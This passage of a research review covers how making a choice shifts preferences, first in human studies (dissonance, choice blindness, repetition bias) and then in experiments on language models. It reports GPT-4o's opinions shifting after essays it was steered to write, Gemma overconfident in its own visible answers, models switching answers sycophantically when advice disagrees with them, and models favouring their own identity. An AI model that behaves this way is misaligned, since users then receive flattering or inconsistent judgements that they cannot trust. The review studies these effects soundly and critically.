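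Other findings on duration are less consistent. *When Flexibility Is Stable* describes two earlier experiments. Frey and colleagues found that the ratings of chosen and rejected books stayed apart for at least 30 minutes. Walster, who used jobs instead of books, found no change immediately after the choice, a shift towards the rejected job after 4 minutes, the usual spreading after 15, and no change after 90. Both experiments predate Chen and Risen's critique. The flaw Chen and Risen identified doesn't fade with time, so it could produce steady spreading like Frey's even if nobody's preferences changed.

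Johansson and colleagues describe a later experiment by Coppin and colleagues in which people decided whether to pay for a smell before they knew what it would be. A week later, they still rated the smells they had paid for as more pleasant. Johansson and colleagues object that people never chose between two smells, so they may simply have been justifying the expense.

These experiments don't show whether people have to remember a choice for it to affect them. Few people would remember dozens of hypothetical holiday choices after three years, but their liking could have changed while they still remembered, and the change could have lasted after they forgot. Johansson and colleagues cite a 2001 study by Lieberman and colleagues that found the effect in patients with amnesia, but that study used the uncorrected design, whose flaw doesn't depend on whether people remember choosing. The card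 trick does show that a false belief about the choice is enough to produce the effect, so the memory need not be accurate.

### What each explanation predicts

Researchers have proposed four main explanations. Two are Festinger's dissonance theory and Bem's self-perception theory. The third is that people work out their preferences more precisely while they deliberate, then choose accordingly. The fourth is that people tend to repeat past actions, whatever reward those actions brought.

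| | When does the preference change? | Can a blind choice change it? | Can choosing a plainly better option change it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dissonance | After choosing | Yes, once people see what they gave up | No |
| Self-perception | After choosing | Yes, if people think the choice reflects their taste | Hardly, as the choice says little about taste |
| Refinement while deliberating | Before choosing | No | No |
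| Repetition | A little after each choice | Yes, slightly | Yes, slightly |

Lee and Holyoak (2023), in *Transient Value Refinements During Deliberation Facilitate Choice*, tested when the change happens. They asked 178 people to rate 100 snacks on a 100-point scale, choose between 50 pairs of them, and rate them all again. One group also rated both snacks on sliders during each choice, just before clicking the one they preferred. By then, the chosen snack had already gained 4.0 points on the rejected one since the first ratings. In the final ratings, the gain had fallen to 2.1 points, about the same as in a group that chose without sliders.

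A third group only moved the sliders, and the snack they rated higher counted as their choice. Their spreading was 6.5 points during the choice and 2.2 at the end. The 6.5 is probably too high, because a careless slider movement could both decide the choice and count as spreading. Lee and Holyoak used simulations to check that noise alone could not explain their results.

Larger changes during deliberation went with faster and more confident choices. Lee and Holyoak conclude that people exaggerate the difference between two options while deciding, which makes the decision easier, and that most of the exaggeration then fades. But someone may settle on a snack before touching the sliders, in which case dissonance or self-perception could already be affecting the ratings.

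Refinement can't explain why preferences changed after a blind choice, when there was nothing to deliberate about, or why people moved towards a face they had considered and rejected. If it did explain the whole effect, no arbitrary choice would become entrenched, because people would only have found out what they already preferred.

Johansson and colleagues favour self-perception over dissonance because participants' pupils showed no sign of discomfort when they missed a swap. This evidence is weak, since wide pupils may indicate surprise more than dissonance, and the two theories make very similar predictions. Self-perception fits the contrast between the photographs and the lotteries. Being given a photograph as "your choice" seems to be evidence of your taste, whereas taking the better odds is not, though dissonance explains the lottery result equally well.

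The effect of choice on preference seems to require little experience of making decisions. *When Not Choosing Leads to Not Liking* reports seven experiments with a total of 189 infants who could not yet talk. Their preferences changed after a choice much as adults' do, and neither a liking for new things nor their existing attitudes to the options explained the change. These results count against theories in which people change their preferences to protect a developed self-concept, but simpler forms of dissonance and self-perception could still apply.

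### Repeating a choice

In *Action repetition biases choice in context-dependent decision-making*, Wagner, Wolf and Kiebel (2025) studied repetition in nine new tasks with 351 participants. They also reanalysed six older datasets, which they say covered 350 people, although the sample sizes they list add up to 305.

In a typical task, people learned about two pairs of symbols by trial and error. Symbols A and C each paid out 70 percent of the time. A's partner, B, paid out 50 percent of the time, and C's partner, D, only 20 percent. After many choices within each pair, people chose between A and C for the first time, and 73 percent chose C. They may have valued C more because it was so much better than D. But they had also chosen C more often than A during learning, because the better symbol was easier to spot in that pair.

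Another task tested these explanations against each other. People saw the A–B pair 50 times and the C–D pair only 30 times, so they chose A more often than C, even though C still stood out more from its partner. This time only 29 percent of the 49 participants preferred C, a reversal that repetition explains and relative value doesn't. But more practice with A also gave people more information about it, and they may have preferred the option they felt surer of. Wagner and colleagues found that people were surer of the value of options they had chosen more often.

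Their model adds a repetition bias to ordinary learning from rewards. After each choice, the biases change as follows, where *η* is the learning rate:

- chosen option: new bias = old bias + *η* × (1 − old bias)
- other options: new bias = old bias + *η* × (0 − old bias)

The probability of choosing an option is proportional to exp(*β* × (learned reward value + bias)), where *β* determines how strongly differences between options affect the choice.

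Suppose two options are equally rewarding, both biases start at 0.5, *η* is 0.1 and *β* is 3. The first choice is random. It moves the bias to 0.55 for the chosen option and 0.45 for the other, which raises the probability of making the same choice again to 57 percent. After ten identical choices, the probability is 88 percent.

The long-run outcome depends on *β*. An option's bias moves towards the share of choices it receives. Near an even split, raising one option's bias by a small amount and lowering the other's by the same amount raises the first option's share by *β*/2 times that amount. If *β* is above 2, the share rises by more than the bias did, so the bias keeps growing. With *β* at 3, it levels off when whichever option got ahead receives about 93 percent of choices. If *β* is below 2, the lead tends to fade.

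The model fitted best in 12 of the 15 datasets and second best in the other three. The results varied more between individuals. In the first of the new tasks, it was the best fit for 43 percent of people, and a model based on relative value was best for 44 percent. Much of the other evidence is a correlation between how often people chose an option while learning and how often they preferred it later. That correlation could arise if some people overrated an option from the start. The task with 50 and 30 trials is better evidence because the experimenters set the number of trials.

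Some of the older experiments temporarily blocked the best option, which forced people to take the second best. The model fitted these data better when forced choices did not add to the repetition bias. This agrees with Sharot and colleagues' finding that only people's own choices changed their ratings.

*Cognitive computational model reveals repetition bias in a sequential decision-making task* (Legler, Cuevas Rivera and colleagues, 2025) found less direct support for the idea that repetition strengthens a choice. Seventy people repeatedly moved a character four steps across a grid, trying to collect a target number of points. The screen highlighted a default route, which was worth the same in both halves of the experiment. If repetition strengthens a choice, people should have used this route more over time. Its use rose from 53.3 to 55.2 percent, which was not significant.

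The main support comes from comparing models. In the model that best fit the group as a whole, the probability of taking a route is proportional to a reward term multiplied by (*α* + the number of times the person has already taken it). The first use doubles the route's weight if *α* is 1, but adds only 1 percent if *α* is 100. However, this model was the best fit for only 27 of the 70 people, while a model without any bias was best for 28 and one with a fixed preference for the default route was best for 15.

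Among the 27, use of the default route did rise significantly, from 46.2 to 51.6 percent. However, Legler and colleagues had selected these people because a model of repetition described them well, so an increase is not surprising.

With equal rewards, the counting rule behaves like Pólya's urn, in which someone draws a ball at random and puts it back with another of the same colour. If there are two routes and *α* is 1, the first route's share of choices is equally likely to settle anywhere between 0 and 100 percent. The first few choices matter most, because each later one changes the proportions less. The counting rule tends to maintain whatever share chance has produced, whereas Wagner and colleagues' rule pushes it towards an extreme or back to an even split. Neither study compared the two rules.

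In *How decisions and the desire for coherency shape subjective preferences over time*, Hornsby and Love (2020) propose that people come to prefer the attributes of what they chose. This could explain a preference for similar options, which a habit of repeating one option would not. In one of their experiments, people chose between two political candidates on trivial grounds, such as whether the candidate liked cats or dogs. Afterwards, they were more likely to agree with a political belief that their candidate turned out to hold, whether it was left-wing or right-wing. In the project-name example, choosing Heron once might favour other bird names too.

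Hornsby and Love's model adjusts its preferences after each choice to make that choice more likely next time. They simulated 10,000 choices between two kinds of option that differed in one attribute, like two beers that taste alike but have different labels. The model started with no preference, but after a few early choices happened to favour one kind, it developed a strong and lasting preference for that kind.

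This result depends partly on how the simulated agent chose. Apart from a 5 percent chance of choosing at random, it always took the option it currently preferred, so even a slight preference decided most choices, and each of those choices strengthened it. An agent that samples in proportion to its preferences doesn't reinforce them this way. If it prefers Heron to Maple 60–40, choosing Heron strengthens that preference by an amount proportional to 0.4, and choosing Maple weakens it by an amount proportional to 0.6. Because it chooses Heron 60 percent of the time and Maple 40 percent, the two effects cancel out on average, and the preference changes only through chance.

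## Essays written under apparent free choice, by people and by GPT-4o

The card trick with swapped photographs changed what people believed they had chosen, while other experiments change whether people believe they had a choice at all. In the largest such study of people, giving them more choice made no difference to their opinions. In a similar experiment on GPT-4o, a 2024 model from OpenAI, wording that offered a choice made a clear difference.

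### Arguing against your own view

The method goes back to a 1959 experiment by Leon Festinger and James Carlsmith, which Buttlar, Solovjeva and colleagues describe in the textbook chapter *Cognitive Dissonance*. People did a boring task, and some then agreed to tell the next participant that it was interesting. Those paid $1 later rated the task as more interesting, but those paid $20 did not. Festinger argued that $20 is a good enough reason to lie, so the lie causes little dissonance. People who lied for $1 had no such excuse, so they reduced the dissonance by coming to believe what they had said.

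Later researchers varied choice instead of pay. In an *induced-compliance* experiment, people write an essay against their own view. For example, students might argue for higher tuition fees. The experimenter reminds some of them that they are free to refuse (high choice) and tells the others to write (low choice). People in the low-choice group can attribute the essay to the experimenter's orders, so dissonance theory predicts that their opinions will change less.

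Nearly everyone agrees to write the essay, which avoids the selection problem in Brehm's experiment but also means that the choice is mostly an illusion. The choice is also not arbitrary, because the writer prefers one side. The experiment tests the narrower question of whether feeling responsible for an action changes a person's opinion.

### The replication in 39 laboratories

*A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance* (Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues, 2024) was based on a 1983 experiment by Croyle and Cooper about banning alcohol on campus. That experiment had only ten people in each condition and reported an effect of 2.40 standard deviations, much larger than the typical effects of 0.81 and 0.51 that two meta-analyses found for such experiments.

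The new study was preregistered and recruited 4,898 students in 19 countries. In 37 of the 39 laboratories, students rated several possible university policies from 1 (strongly disagree) to 9 (strongly agree) at least a week before the session. In the laboratory, students read that their university was considering a large rise in tuition fees, though two laboratories used a different unpopular policy. A committee supposedly had enough arguments against the policy and now wanted arguments for it.

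In the high-choice group, the experimenter said that taking part was voluntary, waited for the student to agree aloud, and asked the student to sign a form. In the low-choice group, the experimenter told the student to begin. A third group, also reminded that they could refuse, suggested other topics for future committees to look into. Everyone had up to five minutes to write three short paragraphs.

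| Average rating | High choice, argued for the policy | Low choice, argued for the policy | High choice, neutral essay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Felt free to decline (1–9) | 6.50 | 4.44 | 6.91 |
| Opinion of the policy after writing (1–9) | 2.60 | 2.66 | 2.14 |
| Change in opinion since the first session | +1.00 | +0.97 | +0.47 |
| Felt uncomfortable while writing (1–5) | 2.13 | 2.16 | 1.87 |

Students who argued for the policy moved about half a point further in their opinions than those who wrote the neutral essay, a difference of 0.31 standard deviations (95 percent confidence interval 0.22 to 0.41). The difference in change between high and low choice was only 0.02 standard deviations (−0.07 to 0.11). These figures come from the 2,724 students who gave both ratings and were not excluded. Most of those excluded had guessed the purpose of the study or were leaving the university. Final ratings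 from a larger group of 3,822 showed the same pattern.

Earlier researchers usually dropped people who refused to write or who included arguments for their own side. Vaidis and colleagues kept them in the main analysis, because people with strong opinions are more likely to ignore the instructions and less likely to change their minds. Dropping them would have removed 11 percent of the high-choice group and 6 percent of the low-choice group. That difference could have created a false effect of choice, much as Brehm's exclusions did. When Vaidis and colleagues repeated the analysis without these people, the two groups still didn't differ significantly.

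The effect of the essay itself has at least two possible explanations. Festinger's original theory required only that people act inconsistently with their beliefs, so the essay could have caused dissonance whether or not students felt free. The discomfort ratings fit this, since both groups that argued for the policy felt worse than the neutral group. But within the high-choice group, the students who felt most uncomfortable ended up liking the policy least. The students may instead have persuaded themselves, because thinking of good reasons for a fee rise can make it seem more reasonable. Their discomfort doesn't rule this out, because an essay can be both unpleasant to write and persuasive.

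### Whether the low-choice group felt free

Eddie and Cindy Harmon-Jones argued in a commentary that the low-choice group felt too free. Its average of 4.44 is close to the middle of the scale, so these students may also have felt dissonance and changed their opinions for the same reason as the high-choice group. Replying for the replication team in *When Replication Fails*, Sleegers, van Leeuwen and colleagues (2024) compared this average with those of 61 earlier studies and agreed that it was unusually high. But the researchers in nine of those studies had reported even higher averages and still interpreted their results as support for dissonance theory.

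Other critics sorted students by how free they said they had felt, rather than by group. Pauer, Linne and Erb (2024) found in *From the Illusion of Choice to Actual Control* that students who argued for the policy moved towards it only if they reported high freedom. Eddie and Cindy Harmon-Jones (2026) write in *Cognitive Dissonance and Journalism* that Lishner reached a similar result in a comment titled *But Did They Really Perceive No (Low) Choice?*

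This brings back the problem that random assignment was supposed to solve. Sleegers and colleagues point out that a student who strongly opposes higher fees may both feel less free when writing in favour of them and be harder to persuade. Dissonance theory also doesn't explain why the relationship ran the other way in the neutral group, where students who felt freer moved less towards the policy. Students also rated their freedom after rating the policy, so someone who had come to support the fee rise could have looked back on the essay as more voluntary.

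A rough calculation shows how far the results are compatible with the critics' view. Suppose that arguing for the policy changed the opinions only of students who rated their freedom above 3.5, and that the ratings follow a normal distribution. About 87 percent of the high-choice group and 63 percent of the low-choice group would then have been above 3.5. Given the essay's half-point effect, the two groups' opinions would have had to differ by about 0.15 points. The confidence interval for changes in opinion allows a difference of up to 0.2 points, but the interval for final ratings, which come from a larger sample, allows only about 0.08. The study therefore makes even this modest effect of choice unlikely and rules out effects as large as those in the older literature.

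Critics also raised practical objections. The Harmon-Joneses suggest that the pandemic, the length of the essays or the unrelated task that students did first may have hidden the effect of choice. They also note that only one of the two experiments in Croyle and Cooper's article showed the predicted change. *Was this Registered Report pilot tested?* objects that the replication team reported no trial run of the procedure before 39 laboratories used it. These objections are weaker because the procedure did produce some effects. The instructions changed how free students felt, and writing the essay changed their opinions. Someone who thinks the pandemic or an earlier task hid the effect of choice has to explain why it didn't also hide the effect of the essay.

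The earlier evidence for an effect of choice is weaker than one would expect from so many experiments. Sleegers and colleagues found 104 earlier studies that used this kind of essay and manipulated choice. The median study had 13.5 people per condition, the largest had 70, and none was preregistered. A study needs 86 people per condition to have an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect of 0.43 standard deviations, which they consider typical in social psychology. Studies this small detect such an effect mainly when chance exaggerates it, and many negative results may have gone unpublished.

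### GPT-4o's essays about Vladimir Putin

*Kernels of Selfhood* (Lehr, Saichandran, Harmon-Jones and colleagues, 2025) reports two preregistered versions of the experiment on GPT-4o. The first used 150 separate conversations in the ChatGPT web interface. In 50 of them GPT-4o wrote an essay of about 600 words in favour of Vladimir Putin, in 50 it wrote one against him, and in 50 it wrote about the normal distribution.

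For the political essays, the researchers told the model that it could freely choose a side, but that they already had several essays for one side and needed more for the other. The model wrote essays for the side that needed more. The researchers discarded and reran the few conversations in which it refused.

The researchers then announced an unrelated task and asked the model to rate Putin's overall leadership, effect on Russia, economic policies and vision, each on a seven-point scale. They told it to use its broad knowledge and not to base its answers on the earlier task. To keep one rating from influencing the next, they went back and replaced each question with the following one, so that the model never saw its previous rating.

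The ratings still shifted in the direction of the essays. They were 2.2 standard deviations higher after a favourable essay than after the essay on statistics, and 1.8 lower after a hostile one.

In the second study, which used 900 new conversations, half of the prompts offered a choice as before. The others told the model which side to write on and ended with a line such as "I insist you write a positive essay about Putin." The table shows the average rating in each condition, in standard deviations from the average across the whole study.

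| Essay | Ordered to write it | Told it could choose |
|---|---|---|
| For Putin | 0.85 | 1.24 |
| Normal distribution | −0.10 | 0.01 |
| Against Putin | −0.91 | −1.08 |
| Gap between the essays for and against | 1.76 | 2.32 |

Ratings were higher after the favourable essays than after the hostile ones even without a choice, and apparent choice widened this gap by about a third. Choice seems to have mattered more for the favourable essays, but the wording that offered it also slightly raised ratings after the essay on statistics. Measured against the ratings for the statistics essay, the favourable and hostile shifts each grew by about a third.

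Lehr and colleagues considered whether GPT-4o had written better essays when it had a choice. They asked Claude 3.5, a model from Anthropic, to rate how clear each of the 600 political essays was, how satisfying its argument was, and how favourable it was to Putin. Controlling for these ratings hardly changed the effect of choice.

The next table compares the two experiments. The numbers are in standard deviations within the groups compared, and positive numbers mean that ratings moved towards the position in the essay.

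| | Students | GPT-4o, for Putin | GPT-4o, against Putin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political essay compared with neutral essay, both with choice | 0.26 | 2.75 | 1.83 |
| Choice compared with no choice, same side | −0.03 | 0.98 | 0.25 |

GPT-4o showed the effect of choice that dissonance theory predicts, but the students did not. The effect sizes are harder to compare because students hold different opinions, which increases the standard deviation and makes the standardized effect look smaller. GPT-4o's ratings varied less because every conversation came from the same model, so it is misleading to say that GPT-4o is ten times as easy to sway as a student.

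### Why apparent choice could affect a model

Lehr and colleagues conclude that GPT-4o has a functional counterpart of the human drive for consistency, and of the sense of self that they think this drive requires. They don't claim that the model is conscious or feels discomfort, and they think the most likely explanation is that it imitates human characteristics. They argue that a favourable essay in the context could make later text more favourable, but that this effect should be equally strong whether the model chose to write the essay or had to. Since choice made a difference, they infer that the essay's presence in the context was not the only cause.

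The assumption that choice shouldn't matter to a system that just continues the text in its context is weak, because the words that offer or deny a choice are part of that context. In ordinary writing, someone who volunteers to praise a politician usually has a higher opinion of that politician than someone whose boss insisted on it. A model that has learned this pattern would give a higher rating after a voluntary essay of praise, even if it had no need to be consistent. The prompts also differed in other ways. Only the choice version included a statement that the researchers were short of essays on one side, and only the other version contained "I insist."

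*Cognitive dissonance in large language models is neither cognitive nor dissonant*, a published commentary, makes a related criticism. It points out that seemingly irrelevant features of a prompt can drastically change a model's answers, and argues that this doesn't require anything like a self. In *Reply to Cummins et al.* (2025), Lehr and colleagues respond to critics who attribute the results to the context. They deny treating the model as human and present new data that they say refute the critics' evidence.

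The hostile essays are also difficult to explain with a strict dissonance account. If GPT-4o already had a low opinion of Putin, writing against him should have caused no dissonance. Yet choice increased the shift after these essays by about as much as after the favourable ones. Dissonance could explain this if the model started out neutral, so that both essays went somewhat beyond its own view. Self-perception theory explains the result more easily, because a freely written essay is evidence of the writer's opinion, whether favourable or hostile. But that inference is very similar to a pattern that a text predictor could have learned from ordinary writing.

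Another possibility is that GPT-4o reproduced a result in its training data. Psychology textbooks described the effect of choice for decades before the large replication appeared, and Lehr and colleagues used a standard instruction from human experiments. This would explain why the model matched the older literature better than it matched the students. Imitation might therefore account for the extra third, but probably not for the large shifts without a choice, because in that literature people change their opinions little or not at all when they have to write the essay.

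The Harmon-Joneses draw the opposite conclusion from the same result, suggesting that GPT-4o's behaviour may be the best proof that the effect exists in people, since the model must have learned it from them. But the model learned from what people wrote, including many psychologists' reports that the effect exists, so we can't tell from its behaviour whether those reports were correct.

Better experiments could separate these explanations. Researchers could keep the essay identical and change only the sentence that offers or denies a choice. They could also tell the model that another writer had produced the essay, either freely or under orders. If the other writer's freedom changed the model's rating of Putin as much as the model's own apparent freedom did, self-consistency would not be needed to explain the effect. Researchers could test whether the model was copying known findings by using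 a procedure that appears in no textbook.

For now, the simplest explanation for most of the shift is that GPT-4o's answers depend on the context, which could also explain the effect of choice. The evidence for a counterpart of cognitive dissonance is weak and comes from one model and one politician, and newer models may respond differently.

### No change to the model

GPT-4o's weights did not change during these experiments. The researchers had switched off ChatGPT's memory feature, so each conversation began with the essay request and no record of earlier conversations. GPT-4o could praise Putin in one conversation and condemn him in the next. Its answers varied somewhat between days and accounts, so the researchers ran one conversation from each condition together on the same day and account.

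GPT-4o's shift therefore isn't entrenchment, however large it was. Vaidis and colleagues also asked for opinions immediately after the essay, so their study doesn't show whether the students' opinions stayed changed either. But the students' brains could have retained some of the change after they left the laboratory. GPT-4o's essays could have affected later conversations only if someone had stored them where the model could read them again or used them as training data. Lehr and colleagues had switched off the setting that lets OpenAI use conversations to improve its models.

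## Models that see their own earlier answers

GPT-4o's essays about Putin contained arguments, and those arguments alone could have changed its later ratings. A one-letter answer or a project name contains no arguments, so if seeing one still makes a model more likely to repeat it, something else must be the cause, such as a tendency to agree with itself. Researchers have tested this by showing models their earlier answers, hiding them, or misreporting them. But models also have preferences before they choose anything in a conversation, and these can lead them to make the same choice twice even if seeing the first choice has no effect.

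### Preferences that come before any choice

In *Bouba Beats Kiki, and Other Regularities in the Subjective Preferences of LLMs*, Blumer, Kumar and colleagues (2026) asked five models to choose between two numbers or two baby names, and ran a similar test with the names of fictional cities. Each set had about 200 items, and each item appeared in two pairs. The models saw every pair in both orders and with 50 wordings of the question, so each model made about 20,000 choices per set.

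All five models preferred larger numbers, choosing the larger one in 70 to 79 percent of comparisons. They also preferred names that were more common among babies born in 2020 (65 to 75 percent), and four of the five clearly favoured names that begin with a vowel. A parent might have a reason to want a current name, but nothing in the question makes 812 a better number than 305. Claude Haiku 4.5 also chose whichever baby name came first in the question 82 percent of the time, a habit the other models barely shared.

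Small changes in wording could strengthen or weaken these preferences. When asked which name it would "put first", Gemini 2.5 Flash nearly always chose the one that came first in the alphabet. With that wording, it would probably choose Heron over Maple, whatever it chose with the other 49 wordings. Other differences between wordings had no obvious explanation.

Blumer and colleagues also measured consistency, by finding the ranking that contradicted the fewest choices. When they settled each pair by a vote across the 50 wordings, 7 percent of the results for names and 17 percent of those for numbers went against the best ranking. The share varied much more between single wordings. For numbers, it was 0.2 percent when the question was which to put first, and about a third when it was which number the model "personally fancied". An experimenter who changes the wording between a first and a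 second choice could therefore mistake the effect of the wording for a change of preference.

The five models shared broad tendencies, but models can still disagree about which particular option is best. In *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions*, Huang, Diggans and colleagues (2026) gave nine models a description of a traveller, a departure airport and a list of 300 US airports, and asked for a probability for each destination. They repeated the request up to 20 times at a low temperature. A model's five most likely destinations usually settled within a few repetitions, and most of the remaining variation was among unlikely ones.

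Different models seldom agreed. Meta's Llama models with 70 billion and 405 billion parameters gave the same top destination for only 30 percent of the travellers, and those with 8 billion and 70 billion did so for 5 percent. Switching between Llama models generally changed the probabilities more than changing the traveller or the departure airport did, although for the two largest models the difference was within the margin of error.

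This disagreement suggests that many of the preferences are arbitrary, since different training produced different ones. It does not prove this, because some airports are better destinations for a given traveller and a model may have judged badly. The disagreement also matters for the project-name example, because a successor model might choose Heron again, or abandon it, for reasons unrelated to the first project.

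### A random choice written into the conversation

*From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) isolates the effect of recording a choice, using a game in which a model sees ten numbered options and is told to choose one secretly. Since the model wrote nothing down, no choice existed, and its later answers were spread across the ten options. When the experimenters instead let the model sample an option and kept the result in the conversation's history, its later answers matched that option in about 99 percent of runs.

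The model was therefore nearly certain to repeat an option it had first drawn at random. But the rules of the game require it to report the option it has already chosen, so it should repeat that option whether or not it prefers it. A test of preference would have to leave the model free to choose differently.

### Showing and hiding the first answer

Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) gave models that freedom in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*. They mainly tested Gemma 3 12B, a small model from Google, on questions about the latitudes of cities, such as whether Ban Pa Sak's is 16.8 or 25.3. The wrong option was always 50 percent above or below the right one, and Gemma answered about three-quarters of these questions correctly.

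A second prompt then repeated the question, described advice from another model, and told Gemma that it could change its answer. Kumaran and colleagues varied three parts of this prompt:

- Gemma's first answer was either visible, as in "My answer is b", or replaced by "xx".
- The other model gave the same answer, gave the opposite answer, or had its answer replaced by "xx".
- The other model's stated accuracy was 50, 60, 70, 80, 90 or 100 percent.

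This makes 2 × 3 × 6 = 36 conditions, and Gemma answered 2,000 questions in each. The other model was fictional, so the experimenters could set its answer and accuracy. The table shows how often Gemma's final answer differed from its first.

| Advice | First answer hidden | First answer shown |
|---|---|---|
| None | about 12% | 0% |
| Same answer | near 0% | 0% |
| Opposite answer | 85.0% | 39.2% |
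| Average | 32.5% | 13.1% |

The 12 percent is an estimate from the other figures in its column. It reflects ordinary variation, because Gemma sampled its answers at temperature 1 and the second prompt differed slightly from the first. A model that chooses one of two answers 60 percent of the time will give different answers in 48 percent of pairs of independent samples. When Gemma could see its first answer and received no advice, it kept every answer, including those with the lowest confidence.

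Seeing the answer also raised Gemma's confidence in it by about 21 percentage points. Kumaran and colleagues calculated confidence from the probabilities that Gemma gave to the two options, after adjusting them to match its actual accuracy. Average confidence almost exactly matched accuracy when Gemma received no advice and its first answer was hidden, but was far too high when the answer was shown, even though the answer added no information about the city. This is a *choice-supportive bias*, extra confidence in an answer because one has already chosen it.

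Asking the model to state its confidence might have given a different result. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026) found that a model's stated confidence reflects its readiness to commit to an answer, while the underlying probabilities better predict whether the answer is correct.

### A control that human studies lack

Researchers can let a model make an ordinary choice, remove that choice from everything it reads next, and ask again. The model's weights stay the same, so it still has whatever preference led to the choice. Experimenters can't make a person forget a choice. Chen and Risen had to compare people who chose early with other people who chose later, and studies that use blind choices prevent people from comparing the options at all.

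The hidden condition therefore measures how often the model repeats its answer without seeing it. If Gemma repeats an answer because it favoured that answer from the start, it should do so equally often whether the answer is visible or not. The gap between the two conditions is the effect of seeing the answer, without the selection problem in Brehm's experiment.

One weakness of the control is that the hidden prompt makes an odd request, which might itself disrupt the model's responses. It tells the model that "xx" has replaced its answer and that it may change this answer without seeing it. However, the model's confidence was accurate in the hidden condition without advice, which suggests that the prompt caused little disruption.

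Developers can use the same idea. *Thinking-in-Bets at Test Time Reduces Sycophantic Revisions in LLM Agents* (2026) describes self-blinding, a method in which a fresh copy of the model evaluates a decision before it sees context that might bias it.

### Believing an answer and liking an option

A latitude question has a right answer, so the experiment measures persistence in a belief. A model that gets three-quarters of its answers right has some reason to treat its earlier answer as evidence, especially if it can't recover the considerations that led to it. Kumaran and colleagues suggest that the visible answer stands in for those considerations. Gemma was still wrong to count the evidence twice, since its confidence in the first answer already reflected what it knew.

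Unlike a latitude question, the choice of the name Heron has no right answer. Having chosen Heron earlier might make a model rate the name more highly or repeat it only for consistency, or it might have no effect. The latitude experiment can't distinguish these possibilities. The closest it comes to an arbitrary choice is a question on which Gemma was close to 50–50, and even there one of the options was wrong.

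Research on how models evaluate options comes closer to measuring liking. In *LLM Agents Can Be Choice-Supportive Biased Evaluators*, Zhuang, Cao and colleagues (2025) adapted memory and evaluation tasks from human studies for 19 models. They found that models could attribute qualities to options, or evaluate them, in ways that supported their initial choices. In these tasks, as in Brehm's, a model can come to rate an option more highly even when no question of fact is at stake.

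### When the answer belongs to another model

Gemma might have kept its answers simply by copying the letter of the earlier answer it was shown. To test this, Kumaran and colleagues asked it which of two numbers was even, which it always got right, and sometimes replaced its answer with the wrong one. Gemma changed 74.5 percent of the wrong answers but only 8.8 percent of its own correct answers. This rules out blind copying when the model can detect an error, but not when it chooses between two equally good names, where there is no error to detect.

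Another possible explanation for the bias was that text in the prompt influences a model more than knowledge stored in its weights. To test this, Kumaran and colleagues listed 400 invented cities with their latitudes in the prompt. The bias remained even though both the first answer and the relevant facts were now in the context.

In the most informative test, they told Gemma that the first answer came from another model of similar size. The table gives the share of answers that changed, averaged over the kinds of advice.

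| Test | First answer hidden | First answer shown |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B, real cities | 32.5% | 13.1% |
| Gemma 3 12B, invented cities | 33.2% | 17.2% |
| Gemma 3 12B, answer credited to another model | 31.3% | 33.2% |
| o1-preview, real cities | 42.6% | 18.1% |

Showing the answer made no significant difference when it was credited to another model. Kumaran and colleagues conclude that the bias comes from a drive for self-consistency, not from anchoring on any visible answer. The study of GPT-4o's essays lacked this kind of comparison.

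However, besides naming a different author, the new prompt said that the other model's accuracy was unknown, which is a reason to ignore its answer. As with GPT-4o's essays, the model may just be imitating ordinary text, in which people contradict themselves less readily than they contradict others.

Other research supports the finding that models treat an answer differently when it is their own. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) reports that six recent open-weight models were up to 26 percent more confident in their own answers than in identical answers from a user. Presenting the model's answer as the user's reduced the overconfidence. Since the answers were identical, the difference must come from how the conversation labels their author.

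Such a label can influence a model even when it is false. In *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models*, Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji (2025) told GPT-4o that it was Gemini, and the model then associated positive words with Gemini instead of GPT. If answers work like names, a model would also favour a choice it never made, provided the conversation presented the choice as its own.

The bias also appeared in Gemma 3 27B and GPT-4o, in addition to the two models in the table. A small DeepSeek model gave no usable result, because it changed its answer more often when the advice agreed with it than when the advice disagreed. Newer models have replaced all of these, so the exact rates may be out of date. The confidence study with six recent models makes it less likely that only the older models had the bias, but it measured confidence in an answer, not how often a model changed it.

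### Giving in to contrary advice

The same models that stuck to their answers also gave too much weight to disagreement. Bayes' rule, which says how far new evidence should change a probability, provides a standard for comparison. Suppose a model is 80 percent sure of answer b, and an adviser who is right 70 percent of the time says a. Its confidence in b should become

(0.8 × 0.3) / (0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7) ≈ 0.63.

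The model should be less sure but keep its answer. With its first answer hidden, Gemma responded to disagreement by lowering its confidence, on average, 2.58 times as much as it should have under Bayes' rule. In this example, a drop that large would leave it 37 percent sure of b, and it would switch to a. When the adviser agreed with it, its confidence rose by only 1.1 times the correct amount.

By the same rule, a model should keep its answer whenever its confidence exceeds the adviser's accuracy. When the adviser was 70 percent accurate, Gemma needed to be about 96 percent confident before it kept its answer more than half the time. When the adviser was 50 percent accurate, it needed to be 77 percent confident, although advice no better than a coin toss should have had no effect.

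When advice disagreed with its answer, Gemma changed 85.0 percent of its answers if they were hidden and 39.2 percent if they were visible. Visibility made little difference for GPT-4o, which changed 87.9 percent of its hidden answers and 83.8 percent of its visible ones. Without advice, GPT-4o changed 35.2 percent of its hidden answers and 0.7 percent of its visible ones. A model can therefore keep nearly all its visible answers when it gets no advice, yet change most of them when advice disagrees.

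Training on human ratings may be partly responsible, since people tend to reward agreement and models can learn to defer. Kumaran and colleagues doubt that deference is the full explanation, because it should also make models overreact to advice that agrees with them. They propose that models have two separate tendencies, to keep a visible answer and to overreact to contradiction.

For an arbitrary preference, these tendencies have opposite effects, though neither effect outlasts the conversation. If Heron is in the context and nobody comments on it, a model will probably stay with it. If the user mentions that another model preferred Maple, the model may switch, since it has no evidence about the names that would justify keeping Heron.

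### Telling a model that it chose the other response

In choice blindness experiments, people defend a photograph as their choice when they had actually rejected it. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tried a similar deception on fifteen models from eight providers, including Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4o-mini. Each model compared 200 pairs of chatbot responses and explained which response in each pair was better. Wu then congratulated the model as if it had preferred the other response and asked what made that response stronger.

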